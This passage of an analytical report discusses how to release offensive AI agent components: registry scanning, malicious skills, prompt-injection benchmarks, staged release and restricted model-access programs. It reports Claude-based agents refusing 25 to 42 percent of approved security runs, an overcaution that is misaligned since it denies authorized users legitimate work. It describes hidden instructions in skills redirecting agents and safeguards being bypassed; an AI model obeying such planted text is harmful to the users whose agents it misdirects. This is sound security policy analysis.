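Security tools do many of the things that malicious software does. For example, a tool that checks how safely a user stores access keys has to read those keys, as would malware that steals them. Firmis Labs, which sells agent security, scanned 40,059 skills and found that security-oriented skills triggered its rules disproportionately often.

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce more false alarms than correct ones when malicious skills are rare. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest:

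- **Correct alarms** = 20 × 90% = 18
- **False alarms** = 980 × 5% = 49

Nearly three in four alarms would be false. The registry could make the scanner less sensitive, but the scanner would then miss more than the two malicious skills it misses now. The registry could also have people check every alarm, which would be manageable for 67 skills but a lot of work for a registry that receives thousands of new versions.

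ClawHub tries to reduce the problem by checking whether a skill's author has disclosed how powerful it is and whether that power fits the skill's stated purpose. Under this approach, which OpenClaw's *Security Audits* sets out, power alone doesn't make a skill suspicious. The login-testing skill could therefore get a high risk rating without a "malicious" verdict, since its description explains why it tries passwords.

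This is fairer to honest authors, but dishonest authors can also write plausible descriptions. Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub that were labeled "Pass" and "Review". OpenClaw warns that a pass is not a guarantee.

ClawHub rejects every skill that contains compiled Python files, whatever the author's intentions, because a flaw prevents one of its scanners from inspecting them. This is a sensible precaution until the scanner's maker fixes the flaw, and an honest author can usually supply the readable source code instead.

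If ClawHub's scanner blocks a skill, the author can download the results, change the skill and submit a new version. Anthropic likewise advises people to edit a blocked skill and upload it again. This works for most skills, but a security tool may trigger the scanner by doing what it was designed to do. If the university group removed the password tests to satisfy a scanner, what remained would not be worth publishing. The group needs a person who can overrule the scanner, and ClawHub does lift moderation holds when it confirms a false positive.

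#### OWASP's list of skill risks

For its risk analysis, ClawHub uses the Agentic Skills Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OpenClaw's documentation says that it uses the list to look for risks such as these:

- hidden or hostile instructions that redirect the agent;
- misuse of the agent's tools;
- exposure of passwords and keys;
- unsafe running of code;
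- false information planted in the agent's memory;
- more freedom to act than the task requires.

A shared list gives authors something to check their skills against before they publish, and lets registries explain their decisions in the same terms. It can't replace judgment about a particular skill, because reading a password file would count as exposure in a recipe finder but as normal operation in a password auditor.

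These risks also mostly affect the person who installs the skill. A good score from a registry that uses the list therefore means the skill is probably safe to run, but it doesn't measure whether releasing the skill was wise.

### Who gets the scanning

ClawHub scans every release, so all its users benefit. Anthropic offers a scanner for skills and plugins that an organization's members upload, but only to Enterprise plan customers. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scanner skips anything that was in the organization before an administrator turned it on, skills that people make with Claude, and all MCP servers. It is also unavailable to organizations with certain privacy arrangements, including those set up to handle US medical records.

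Skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API aren't scanned either. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* tells developers to rely on a review checklist and pinned versions.

Novaknown criticizes Anthropic for scanning add-ons only for Enterprise customers. Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace in February to companies on the Team plan, which can have as few as two people, but when it began scanning in August, it covered only the Enterprise plan. That plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many people as it has. Anthropic advises customers without the scanner to use trusted sources and examine anything else thoroughly. Small companies seldom have anyone who can do that examination, and a Team administrator can't see the files in the skills that employees create.

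The criticism is fair for uploaded skills but applies less to skills from Anthropic's own directory, which the company reviews for everyone. Under its terms for developers, however, Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" the software it lists, although it may test or remove it at any time.

Organizations with medical records may have a good reason to do without the scan, since it involves sending a skill's contents for processing and their privacy arrangements may not allow that. Still, some organizations with the most sensitive data have to find another way to check what they install. Limiting protection to those on an expensive plan is even worse, because the small organizations the university group wants to help are the least able to check a skill themselves.

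### Fixed versions

A skill can change after someone has installed it. The security company ESET warns that a developer could make a helpful skill malicious for a day and change it back before anyone noticed. A registry can rescan each new version, as ClawHub and Anthropic do. If an administrator overrules Anthropic's scanner for one version, the exception doesn't cover later versions.

Users can also block automatic updates to a ClawHub skill by pinning it. The updater skips pinned skills, and OpenClaw's command-line tool won't overwrite them even in a forced reinstall. A user who has read a skill's code can therefore keep running exactly what they read. Pinning fixes only the files in the skill's folder, so it's most useful when the folder contains all of the skill's scripts and instructions.

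Pinning holds back repairs as well as attacks. If the university group corrects its password-saving script, everyone who pinned the old version keeps the flaw. Some package managers for ordinary software compromise by waiting one to three days before offering a new release, which gives other people time to notice problems. For skills, a short wait would make sense for routine updates, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The exception would need care, since an attacker with a stolen account could call any update urgent.

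### What the author still has to do

Registries leave most of the maintenance to authors. ClawHub doesn't patch other people's skills, and it directs anyone who finds a flaw to the publisher. Anthropic requires developers in its directory to give verified contact details, document how their software works, and deal with problems within a reasonable time. According to Novaknown, developers must also agree to cover Anthropic's losses if their software causes the company legal trouble.

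For the university group, these duties would mean:

- giving a contact address that somebody actually reads, and answering reports of flaws;
- releasing each fix as a new version, and stating plainly when it fixes a security problem, so that people who pinned the old one know to move;
- keeping the description and the list of required permissions accurate as the skill changes;
- protecting the publishing account, because an intruder could send an update to everyone who trusts the group;
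- reporting copies that pretend to come from the group.

ClawHub makes the fourth duty easier for plugins than for skills. A plugin's author can restrict releases to a particular GitHub project, with no long-lived password to steal. The standard publishing process for skills still uses a stored access token, even though skills can also carry scripts.

Authors owe none of these duties to the owners of websites that someone else tests with the skill. A registry can remove a careless author's listing, but its rules don't require the author to do anything for a shop that suffers a break-in. The group could still publish advice to help site owners recognize its tests in their records.

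University projects also end when students graduate or grants run out, and people continue to install the skill after the contact address stops working. Before that happens, the group should hand the skill to a maintainer it trusts or mark it as unmaintained. If it can do neither, it should withdraw the listing so that new users don't rely on a login checker whose advice nobody updates.

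## Which parts do authors publish, withhold or delay?

Few researchers who build offensive agents withhold anything for security reasons. Those who do usually publish their tests and results but hold back working exploits, full run logs and other material that an attacker could reuse directly. Some delay releasing a part until a software fix is ready, and one chemistry team tied its release to future government regulation. These measures protect people less when the missing parts are easy to rebuild.

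### GPT-2's staged release

In a staged release, authors publish an artifact in steps and let time, fixes or new evidence determine when the next step comes. OpenAI made the practice well known in AI with its language model GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abusive posts in bulk. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. Larger versions followed over nine months:

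| Month in 2019 | Largest public version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between these steps, OpenAI shared larger versions with outside researchers, who studied how convincing the text was and how people might misuse it. *GPT-2: 1.5B release*, OpenAI's announcement of the last step, reports a Cornell University survey in which people gave text from the 774-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, and text from the full model 6.91. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

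That doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse, because the model may have been less useful to attackers than OpenAI feared. The delay also didn't keep a model of this size out of circulation until November, because the Brown University students published their copy in August. Critics also objected that outside researchers couldn't properly check OpenAI's results without the model. The stages were more useful for gathering evidence, because researchers could compare each version with the next.

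The university group can't publish a smaller version of its login-testing skill in the same way, but it can publish some parts and withhold others.

### What each part adds

| Part | Value to other researchers | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Explains the method and results | Ideas, and sometimes enough detail to rebuild the rest |
| Benchmark | Lets them repeat the test with other agents | Practice material and a way to measure progress |
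| Harness | Lets them run the agent under the same conditions | A working agent, if the harness is an offensive one |
| Prompts | Show exactly what the model was told | Instructions to reuse, though they may add little |
| Exploits | Prove that the agent's successes were real | Access to systems that still have the flaw |
| Run logs | Show what the agent did, including its failures | Working attack steps, and sometimes private data |
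| Stored strategies | Show what the agent learned from earlier attempts | The benefit of that learning without the cost |
| Credentials | Almost nothing | Access to somebody's accounts |

In release statements, "harness" can mean either an agent's own software or the program that runs a benchmark and scores the results. Publishing a benchmark's harness is usually much safer than publishing an agent's, because the user still has to supply the agent.

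An offensive harness may add less capability than its headline results suggest. *Baselines Before Architecture* compared ordinary coding agents with two purpose-built penetration-testing systems on 104 practice websites. With similar models, the purpose-built systems solved only 5 to 10 percentage points more. The comparison is rough because the scores for those systems came from earlier papers with different budgets. Replacing the model made a bigger difference, raising one coding agent's average from 67 to 92 percent. Security-specific prompts lowered that agent's score, so withholding them would not have protected anyone.

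Run logs are harder to replace, because a model may act differently when someone repeats the test. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists what a useful record contains, including the versions of the model and the scoring program, the state of the environment, and the random seed. Its own records also include hashes of the prompts and outputs. As with Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, an author could withhold a prompt but publish its hash, and later prove that the prompt hadn't changed.

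### Four release statements

Four papers differ in which parts of their work they publish, withhold or delay. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in 13 Android apps. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou et al., 2026) introduces OpenClaw-IPI, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. *RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tests a defense against malicious skills. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao et al., 2026) assembles a library of 216,938 skills for general use.

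| | Public | On request | Promised for later | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCybench | Test harness, app environments, 495 checks, 5 reference flaws | Nothing listed | Other reference flaws, as fixes ship | Exploits and run logs |
| OpenClaw-IPI (planned) | Benchmark definitions, scoring rules, test harness, prompt excerpts | Executable prompts, stored strategies, attack texts, generation records | The whole release, after a warning to maintainers | Credentials, private system data, user records |
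| RuntimeTickets | The paper | Files that make the malicious cases work, prompts, detailed results | The defense's code, on publication | Nothing further listed |
| SkillCenter | All the skills and the software behind the library | Nothing listed | A list of skills later found unsafe | Nothing listed |

#### Publishing the test without the answers

MobileCybench's 495 probes are small programs that test whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules. One rule might be that only a file's owner can read it. A probe doesn't have to mention any particular flaw, so Zhang and colleagues could publish all 495 while some flaws remained unfixed.

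The team found 23 new flaws and reported them to the apps' maintainers, who confirmed 12 and patched 7 of those. For five flaws that were already public, the release pairs a vulnerable version of the app with a repaired one, so that other researchers can tell which flaw an agent has found. The team will add more pairs as fixes ship. This approach uses coordinated disclosure where it is needed without delaying the rest of the benchmark. But the release statement sets no deadline, so if a maintainer never fixes a flaw, the team may never release that pair.

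Publishing the probes also has a scientific drawback. The agents in the study had no access to them, but future models may be trained on them and score better for that reason.

Pirch and colleagues, who studied the security of agents similar to OpenClaw, decided to publish their attacks as well as their test. They argued that other people need the attack cases to find out whether such agents are secure. This is a good reason when a defense has to be tested against many kinds of attack. It would be a weaker reason to publish MobileCybench's exploits, which work against particular apps that people have on their phones. Pirch and colleagues promised to release their materials once the paper is accepted, so the delay depends on the publication schedule and not on any fix.

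#### Withholding what makes an attack work

For OpenClaw-IPI, Hou and colleagues plan to restrict the parts that attackers could reuse most easily. Restricting the stored strategies is sensible because attacks that used them succeeded 23 to 29 percentage points more often than similar attacks without them. Other researchers could still see how the benchmark defines success and run their own attacks on its imitation tools and invented records, but they would need the restricted files to repeat the reported attacks exactly.

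Gao and colleagues had less to withhold, because every malicious skill they tested was already public in another team's dataset. They withheld the task files and settings that make those skills cause harm when a real agent runs them. This is more sensible than trying to restrict the skills themselves.

But the same restriction covers their detailed results. Their defense stopped every attempted attack and blocked no harmless skill, and readers have good reason to check a perfect score. A table of results is unlikely to help an attacker unless it includes the attacks. It would be better to publish the table and restrict only the files that make the attacks work.

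#### Publishing everything with a warning

SkillCenter is the most open of the four releases, although nobody screened its skills for safety. Sha and colleagues warn that the library may contain hostile instructions or exposed credentials, and advise against using it with unsupervised agents outside a sealed environment. Nearly half the skills (102,373) come from GitHub and ClawHub, and the rest come from an automated process that checks quality and sources. The two groups are in separate bundles, so users can avoid the riskier one.

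The warning is honest, but users who need it may never read the paper, because SkillCenter includes a command that detects a user's project type and automatically installs matching bundles. The library can also keep skills that a registry has since removed.

Sha and colleagues plan a denylist that would let managed agents ignore unsafe skills in bundles they have already downloaded. This would improve on removing a listing, but the denylist would have to detect near-copies. The team found 41 copies of one Anthropic skill in 35 code repositories, with the same body but different opening lines.

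The benefits of releasing so many skills are still uncertain. When the team searched the library by keyword and gave the results to four models, the models did no better than with irrelevant skills. On 18 questions that needed facts from a particular skill, supplying that skill raised the success rate from zero to 69 percent. The library contains useful knowledge, but its search tool often fails to find it. Basic safety screening before release would have been a minor drawback for users by comparison.

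### Collections of malicious code

Researchers need real examples of malicious software to build and test detectors, but the examples are also ready-made attacks. Gao and colleagues cite collections of malicious software packages, including *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm and colleagues, 2020), as precedents for restricting access. Some researchers who collect malicious skills now restrict access to their collections too.

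*Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a partial release of data on 157 malicious skills. The researchers published their labels and analysis software, but give the full samples only to applicants who meet stated conditions. They left out links to the malicious code and the names of the skills' authors. Withholding the names also protects anyone they might have accused by mistake.

This kind of access can work. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* obtained a set of 157 skills, all labeled malicious, directly from the researchers who compiled it. This was apparently the same collection. Human reviewers later judged some of the skills benign. Outsiders could hardly have found such errors from the labels alone, which is a strong argument for sharing the samples with at least some of them.

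*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), by contrast, releases its malicious skills openly, on the grounds that attackers could already get them from public marketplaces and a convenient collection mainly helps defenders. That argument is weaker if the marketplaces remove the skills after researchers report them, because the dataset may then be the easiest place to find them. Removal is a realistic outcome, since the registries removed or delisted all 157 skills in the restricted collection.

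Credentials are easier to withhold because detectors can still learn from the surrounding code, and researchers can study it without a working password. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) withholds the exact text of five records that contain sensitive credentials and provides cleaned versions instead.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) documents many malicious skills but omits some that were still active or contained sensitive information. Withholding an active skill's code makes sense, but people who have installed the skill still need its name.

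### Coscientist and ChemCrow

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an AI agent that plans and carries out chemistry experiments. The researchers published simplified code and the outputs behind their measurements. They said they would fully release the data, code and prompts only after the United States had developed regulations for AI, because of safety concerns. The paper's reviewers could use a web version of the system.

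The paper doesn't specify which regulations would be enough, so it's hard to tell when this condition would be met. A presidential order on AI was already in force when the paper appeared in December 2023, and the next president revoked it in January 2025. Boiko and colleagues also wrote that others could reproduce their results with existing agent frameworks. If so, withholding the code mainly slowed other researchers, and would have done little more than slow a capable attacker.

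Authors sometimes release incomplete code for reasons other than safety, as with ChemCrow, another chemistry agent. Bran and colleagues, in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), connected a language model to 18 tools for tasks such as planning how to make a molecule. The public code includes fewer tools. According to its documentation, this is because of restrictions on the outside services that some tools rely on, and the public version won't give the same results as the paper. The public version does include checks for controlled chemicals and explosives, but anyone with the code can remove them.

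### Grading a skill before release

A reviewer can also recommend a limited release for a skill that isn't ready for everyone. In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) developed an automated audit that gives medical research skills one of four grades. They tested it on 75 skills, which experts also graded independently.

| Score out of 100 | Grade | Skills with this grade from the experts |
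|---|---|---|
| 85 or more | Production Ready | 17 |
| 75–84 | Limited Release | 15 |
| 60–74 | Beta Only | 31 |
| Below 60 | Reject | 12 |

The audit examines a skill's files and then tests what the skill produces:

**Final score = 0.4 × score for the files + 0.6 × average score in the tests**

If the login-testing skill scored 90 for its files and 75 in the tests, its final score would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81, enough for a limited release. Some faults, such as invented citations or serious security flaws in the code, lead to rejection whatever the score.

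The experts placed 57 percent of the skills below Limited Release. The sample included early drafts, so this isn't an estimate for published skills.

The grades are also less exact than the thresholds make them seem. The experts disagreed about the grade for 48 of the 75 skills, and the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 12.4 points, more than the width of the whole Limited Release band. Agreement was higher between the audit and the experts' average (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement) than between the experts themselves (0.30). But averaging two reviewers' scores reduces noise, which makes the average easier to match than either reviewer's own score.

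A registry could use grades like these to keep unfinished skills away from most users. But like security scans, these grades don't measure what an attacker could do with a good skill, so a registry that wanted to limit misuse would need a separate grade for misuse risk.

### Could a current model rebuild the missing parts?

Withholding a part does little good if an attacker can ask a model to recreate it. PaperBench, an early measure of this ability, tests whether AI agents can replicate machine learning papers. The best agent in the original 2025 tests scored 21 percent, a figure that *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) cites as a reason not to let AI replace human reviewers. Models have improved greatly since those tests. An attacker also has an easier task than a scientist, because a rebuilt tool only has to work, not reproduce the paper's results.

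MobileCybench provides more recent evidence, although it wasn't designed to answer this question. The best agent broke at least one security rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it attacked from another app on the same phone. It had two attempts of two hours each per app and no access to the readable source code. All five agents found the same four flaws. Someone running similar agents on apps that are still unpatched could therefore probably produce some of the exploits that Zhang and colleagues withheld.

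Withholding finished exploits is still reasonable, because they would save an attacker time, money and failed attempts. Model providers can create further obstacles. The two agents that used Claude models refused to continue in 25 and 42 percent of their runs, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work.

The protection from withholding parts of a release is also likely to weaken over time. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes research packages designed for AI agents, and considers a package sufficient if a capable enough agent could reproduce the main claim from it without help, even if no current agent can. A package published today could therefore become easier to reproduce as models improve, which is useful for science. For the same reason, next year's models might be able to complete a partial release that today's models can't.

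Before publishing, authors could test whether withholding a part would keep others from rebuilding it. They could give a current model the paper and the public parts, ask it to rebuild the withheld part in a sealed environment, and compare the result with the original. If the rebuilt version works almost as well, there is little reason to withhold the original. If it fails, the authors have some evidence that withholding helps, but they should repeat the test when a much better model appears. None of the four release statements mentions such a test.

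### Do the later releases happen?

OpenAI kept its promise to consider releasing more of GPT-2, and published the full model within nine months. It's mostly too early to judge whether the agent projects will follow through. Gao and colleagues promised to release their code on publication, and Hou and colleagues said they plan to release OpenClaw-IPI. The release of MobileCybench's remaining reference flaws depends on work by the apps' maintainers.

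A promise to publish later is easier to check if it has a date, and without one a temporary delay can become permanent by default. MobileCybench could say that it will add a reference flaw when the fix ships, or reconsider after a fixed number of days if the fix hasn't shipped. Coscientist could have set a date to review its decision even if the regulations hadn't arrived by then.

Authors who promise to share restricted samples on request also need to make sure that someone can do so after the project ends. *Do Not Mention This to the User* placed its public materials in a permanent archive, which protects those files, but someone must still answer requests for the restricted samples.

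### Dividing the login-testing skill

The university group could divide its skill as follows:

| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference document, report template and repair advice | Publish now | They help site owners and tell attackers little that is new |
| Practice login pages | Publish now | Other people can test the skill without touching a real site |
| Written instructions and general scripts | Publish now, with a low limit on login attempts | Small organizations need them, and similar tools already exist |
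| Check for the flaw in the open-source login program | Publish after a patch and time to update | It would point attackers to sites that are still vulnerable |
| Logs from the dozen test sites | Publish totals only | The owners agreed to a test, not to publicity |
| Passwords and access keys from the tests | Delete | Nobody needs them to repeat the research |

Whether to publish the general scripts is the hardest decision. Withholding them may add little protection, because the written instructions explain what each script does and a coding agent could probably write replacements. A small organization that wanted to check its own site might not know whether those replacements were safe or correct.

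The group can test whether withholding its original scripts is useful by giving a current coding agent only the instructions and running the scripts it writes on the practice pages. If the agent's scripts find most of the same weaknesses, withholding the originals would mainly burden the organizations the skill is meant to help. If they find far fewer, the group has a reason to consider sharing the originals only with people who can show they own the sites they want to test.

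## How does restricted access work, and what does it cost?

Restricted access means giving an artifact, or the use of it, only to people who meet stated conditions. The university group could share its login-testing scripts only with people who prove they own the sites they want to test. It could send these people the files, admit them to a membership program, or run the scripts on its own server and return only the results. Running the scripts itself would give the group the most control but also the most work. Any small organization that failed the checks would get no help.

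Few developers of agent components have tried restricting access. Most recent experience with it comes from AI models, because Anthropic and OpenAI now decide who may use their most capable models for security work.

### Three forms of restriction

An author who shares files on request checks each applicant, asks for a signed use agreement, and sends a copy. The researchers who collected 157 malicious skills share their full samples on request. In a vetted membership, the owner approves people or organizations and can set conditions that still apply after they join. Under structured access, users access the artifact through a hosted service and never receive a copy.

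| | Files on request | Vetted membership | Structured access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Once, before the author sends the files | On joining, and again if the owner requires renewal | On joining, with a login for each use |
| Permitted uses | A written promise | Membership terms, which the owner can update | Terms, plus software that refuses forbidden requests |
| Logging | None after the download | Whatever members agree to report | The operator can record every request |
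| Revocation | The author can only withhold later versions | The owner can end the membership or let a license key expire | The operator can close the account at once |
| If a copy leaks | Anyone can use it | Anyone can use it, unless it needs a valid key | Users have no copy to leak, but a thief could steal a login or the original |

An owner can combine these forms. Anthropic, for example, vets organizations and then gives them access to a model that it hosts.

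### A biological precedent

DNA manufacturers use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*) found that AI could redesign known toxins so that some of this software missed them. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the result and improve the screening, but the same material could help someone order a dangerous sequence.

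Wittmann and colleagues arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to handle access requests. IBBIS considers who the applicants are and what they plan to do. It divides the material into tiers by hazard, and recipients sign a use agreement. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers had no such arrangement available.

Developers of agent components could use a similar intermediary, so that they wouldn't have to judge every applicant or answer requests for years after a project ends. But IBBIS still has to trust recipients once they have the files. Its work also suits material that only a few specialists need, whereas thousands of small organizations could request the login-testing skill, too many for a committee to examine.

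### The argument for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that the debate over publication norms has focused too much on which information to publish. Software is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who hosts it can let people use it without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it.

Shevlane thinks publishing only part of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because anyone with enough information to use the technology at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no text from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them all of its output, including the offensive answers. Authors also can't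 recall published information that turns out to be dangerous.

According to Shevlane, a developer needs controls on use, which determine who can do what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from removing those limits or building a version without them. The login-testing skill has only a control on use, its permission check. If the group ran the tests on its own server, an attacker could not delete that check.

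After release, the operator of a hosted service can also limit how many requests each user makes, withdraw a feature that proves dangerous, or close the accounts of people who break the rules. Developers can try to use license keys or disguised code to protect software that runs on a user's own computer, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle".

#### Which components an author can host

Shevlane wrote about trained models, but the argument applies to any component that can run on someone else's computer:

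| Component | Can the author host it? | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | Yes | The agent's answers or reports |
| MCP server | Yes | The results of each tool |
| Scripts in a skill | Yes, if the author turns them into an online tool | The results of each script |
| Written instructions in a skill | Hardly, because the user's agent has to read them | The full text |

The university group could therefore publish the written instructions and keep the scripts on its server if its test with a coding agent showed that the scripts were hard to replace.

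Hosting would also require the group to pay for the server, keep it running after the grant ended, and protect a growing list of websites with weak logins. Shevlane acknowledges that the cost may be too high for many academic laboratories and suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access. A similar platform for security tools would help authors who can't run a service themselves, though it would still need funding.

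### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations access to its strongest models for defensive security work. It restricts access to the models but lets members use any skills and tools with them. It is still useful for judging restricted access because much of its history is public, including who got access, how the rules changed, and how soon others had something similar.

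#### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the program on April 7, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar models, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. It also wanted time to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

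The launch partners were eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so they never had a copy of it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

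#### The dispute over wider access

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the plan would bring the total to about 120 organizations, and that the White House objected because of security and a shortage of computing power. The source was an anonymous official. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing further members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

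If the reports of government opposition were right, that opposition either ended soon or didn't prevent a larger expansion. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organizations in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

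#### Looser sharing rules

At first, members had to keep their findings within the program. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings, tools, best practices and code with outsiders, including regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Quartz reports that members had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets.

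The change came amid pressure from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. This objection is convincing because a warning is much less dangerous than the model that produced it. A company may have good reasons to limit who can search for flaws, but those reasons don't justify keeping quiet about a flaw that threatens someone outside the program. Ordinary disclosure rules already cover when to publish the details.

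#### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But Happe and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, already had comparable capabilities.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9, nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk security requests and passed them to a less capable model, so the public didn't get everything that Glasswing members had. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately made the blocks broad and expected them to affect some legitimate work. Amazon's researchers soon bypassed these safeguards.

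By early June, members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but nine weeks was too short to fix most of them. A temporary restriction gives defenders less of an advantage if it ends before they can fix what they find.

#### What carries over to agent components

Component developers can copy some of Glasswing's methods, such as vetting organizations, requiring secure accounts, and expanding access in steps. They can't expect the same head start, because only a few companies can train a model like Mythos Preview, while a capable programmer with a coding agent may be able to rebuild a skill or a harness in days.

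Anthropic also restricted some components. In June, it began releasing the tools it had built to help Glasswing members find flaws faster, but only to trusted security teams that asked for them. If the teams run the tools themselves, this is closer to files on request than to structured access, because Anthropic would have to rely on the teams to keep their copies private.

Claude Security, a later product, is a better example for authors to follow. Customers of this Anthropic code-scanning service can have Claude Mythos 5 examine their own code, but they receive only a list of findings and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users give the model instructions directly. The university group could do the same by returning a repair report to each site owner and never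 accepting free-form commands.

### The access programs at the end of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now have tiered programs that remove some of their models' security restrictions for approved users. The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

#### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which expanded to three tiers in October, individuals can apply only for the lowest:

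| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organizations | None for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, building offensive tools and exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, with a review involving the US government | 25 |

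An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its registration details and confirms that its accounts meet security requirements. An organization applying for the Red Team tier also provides evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has made the two-week target hard to meet.

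Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage in every tier. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Existing Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access.

Members can't simply pass their access on. The university group would need separate approval to test other people's websites with this access. It could apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff use the model and the site owners receive only finished reports. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers give the model instructions.

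The small shops that the login-testing skill is meant to help may have trouble qualifying for Red Team Access. A shop would need it if Claude treated the tests as penetration testing and refused to run them, but it has no testing team or security certificate to show. It would then have to hire an approved firm, which is the expense the skill was meant to save it.

#### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak program has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including exploit development. Both are open to approved individuals and organizations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits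 on use, and legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys.

The two tiers differ greatly on the riskiest work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards and 2 percent under Blue. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself still refused these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model available under Red at the time, completed 95 percent.

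OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger specialized model, on November 5. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, a level GPT-5.6-Cyber had not reached, and initially offered it only to selected Red customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). So even approval for the higher tier doesn't guarantee access to the newest model.

OpenAI lets individuals apply for access to do offensive security work, whereas Anthropic requires an organization. OpenAI's approach is fairer to independent researchers, who find many flaws. But an organization has more to lose by breaking the rules, and it can supervise its staff. When an author is deciding who should receive a component, an applicant's record of reported flaws may be better evidence than the size of their employer.

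### What restriction costs

#### Unequal access

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies and researchers can use the best models. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell these models, so they profit from a system in which they choose the customers.

Looser sharing rules didn't remove the advantage of membership. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, critics objected that members still saw what the model could do before everyone else. A bank outside the program might receive a warning about one flaw, but it couldn't use the model to examine its own software.

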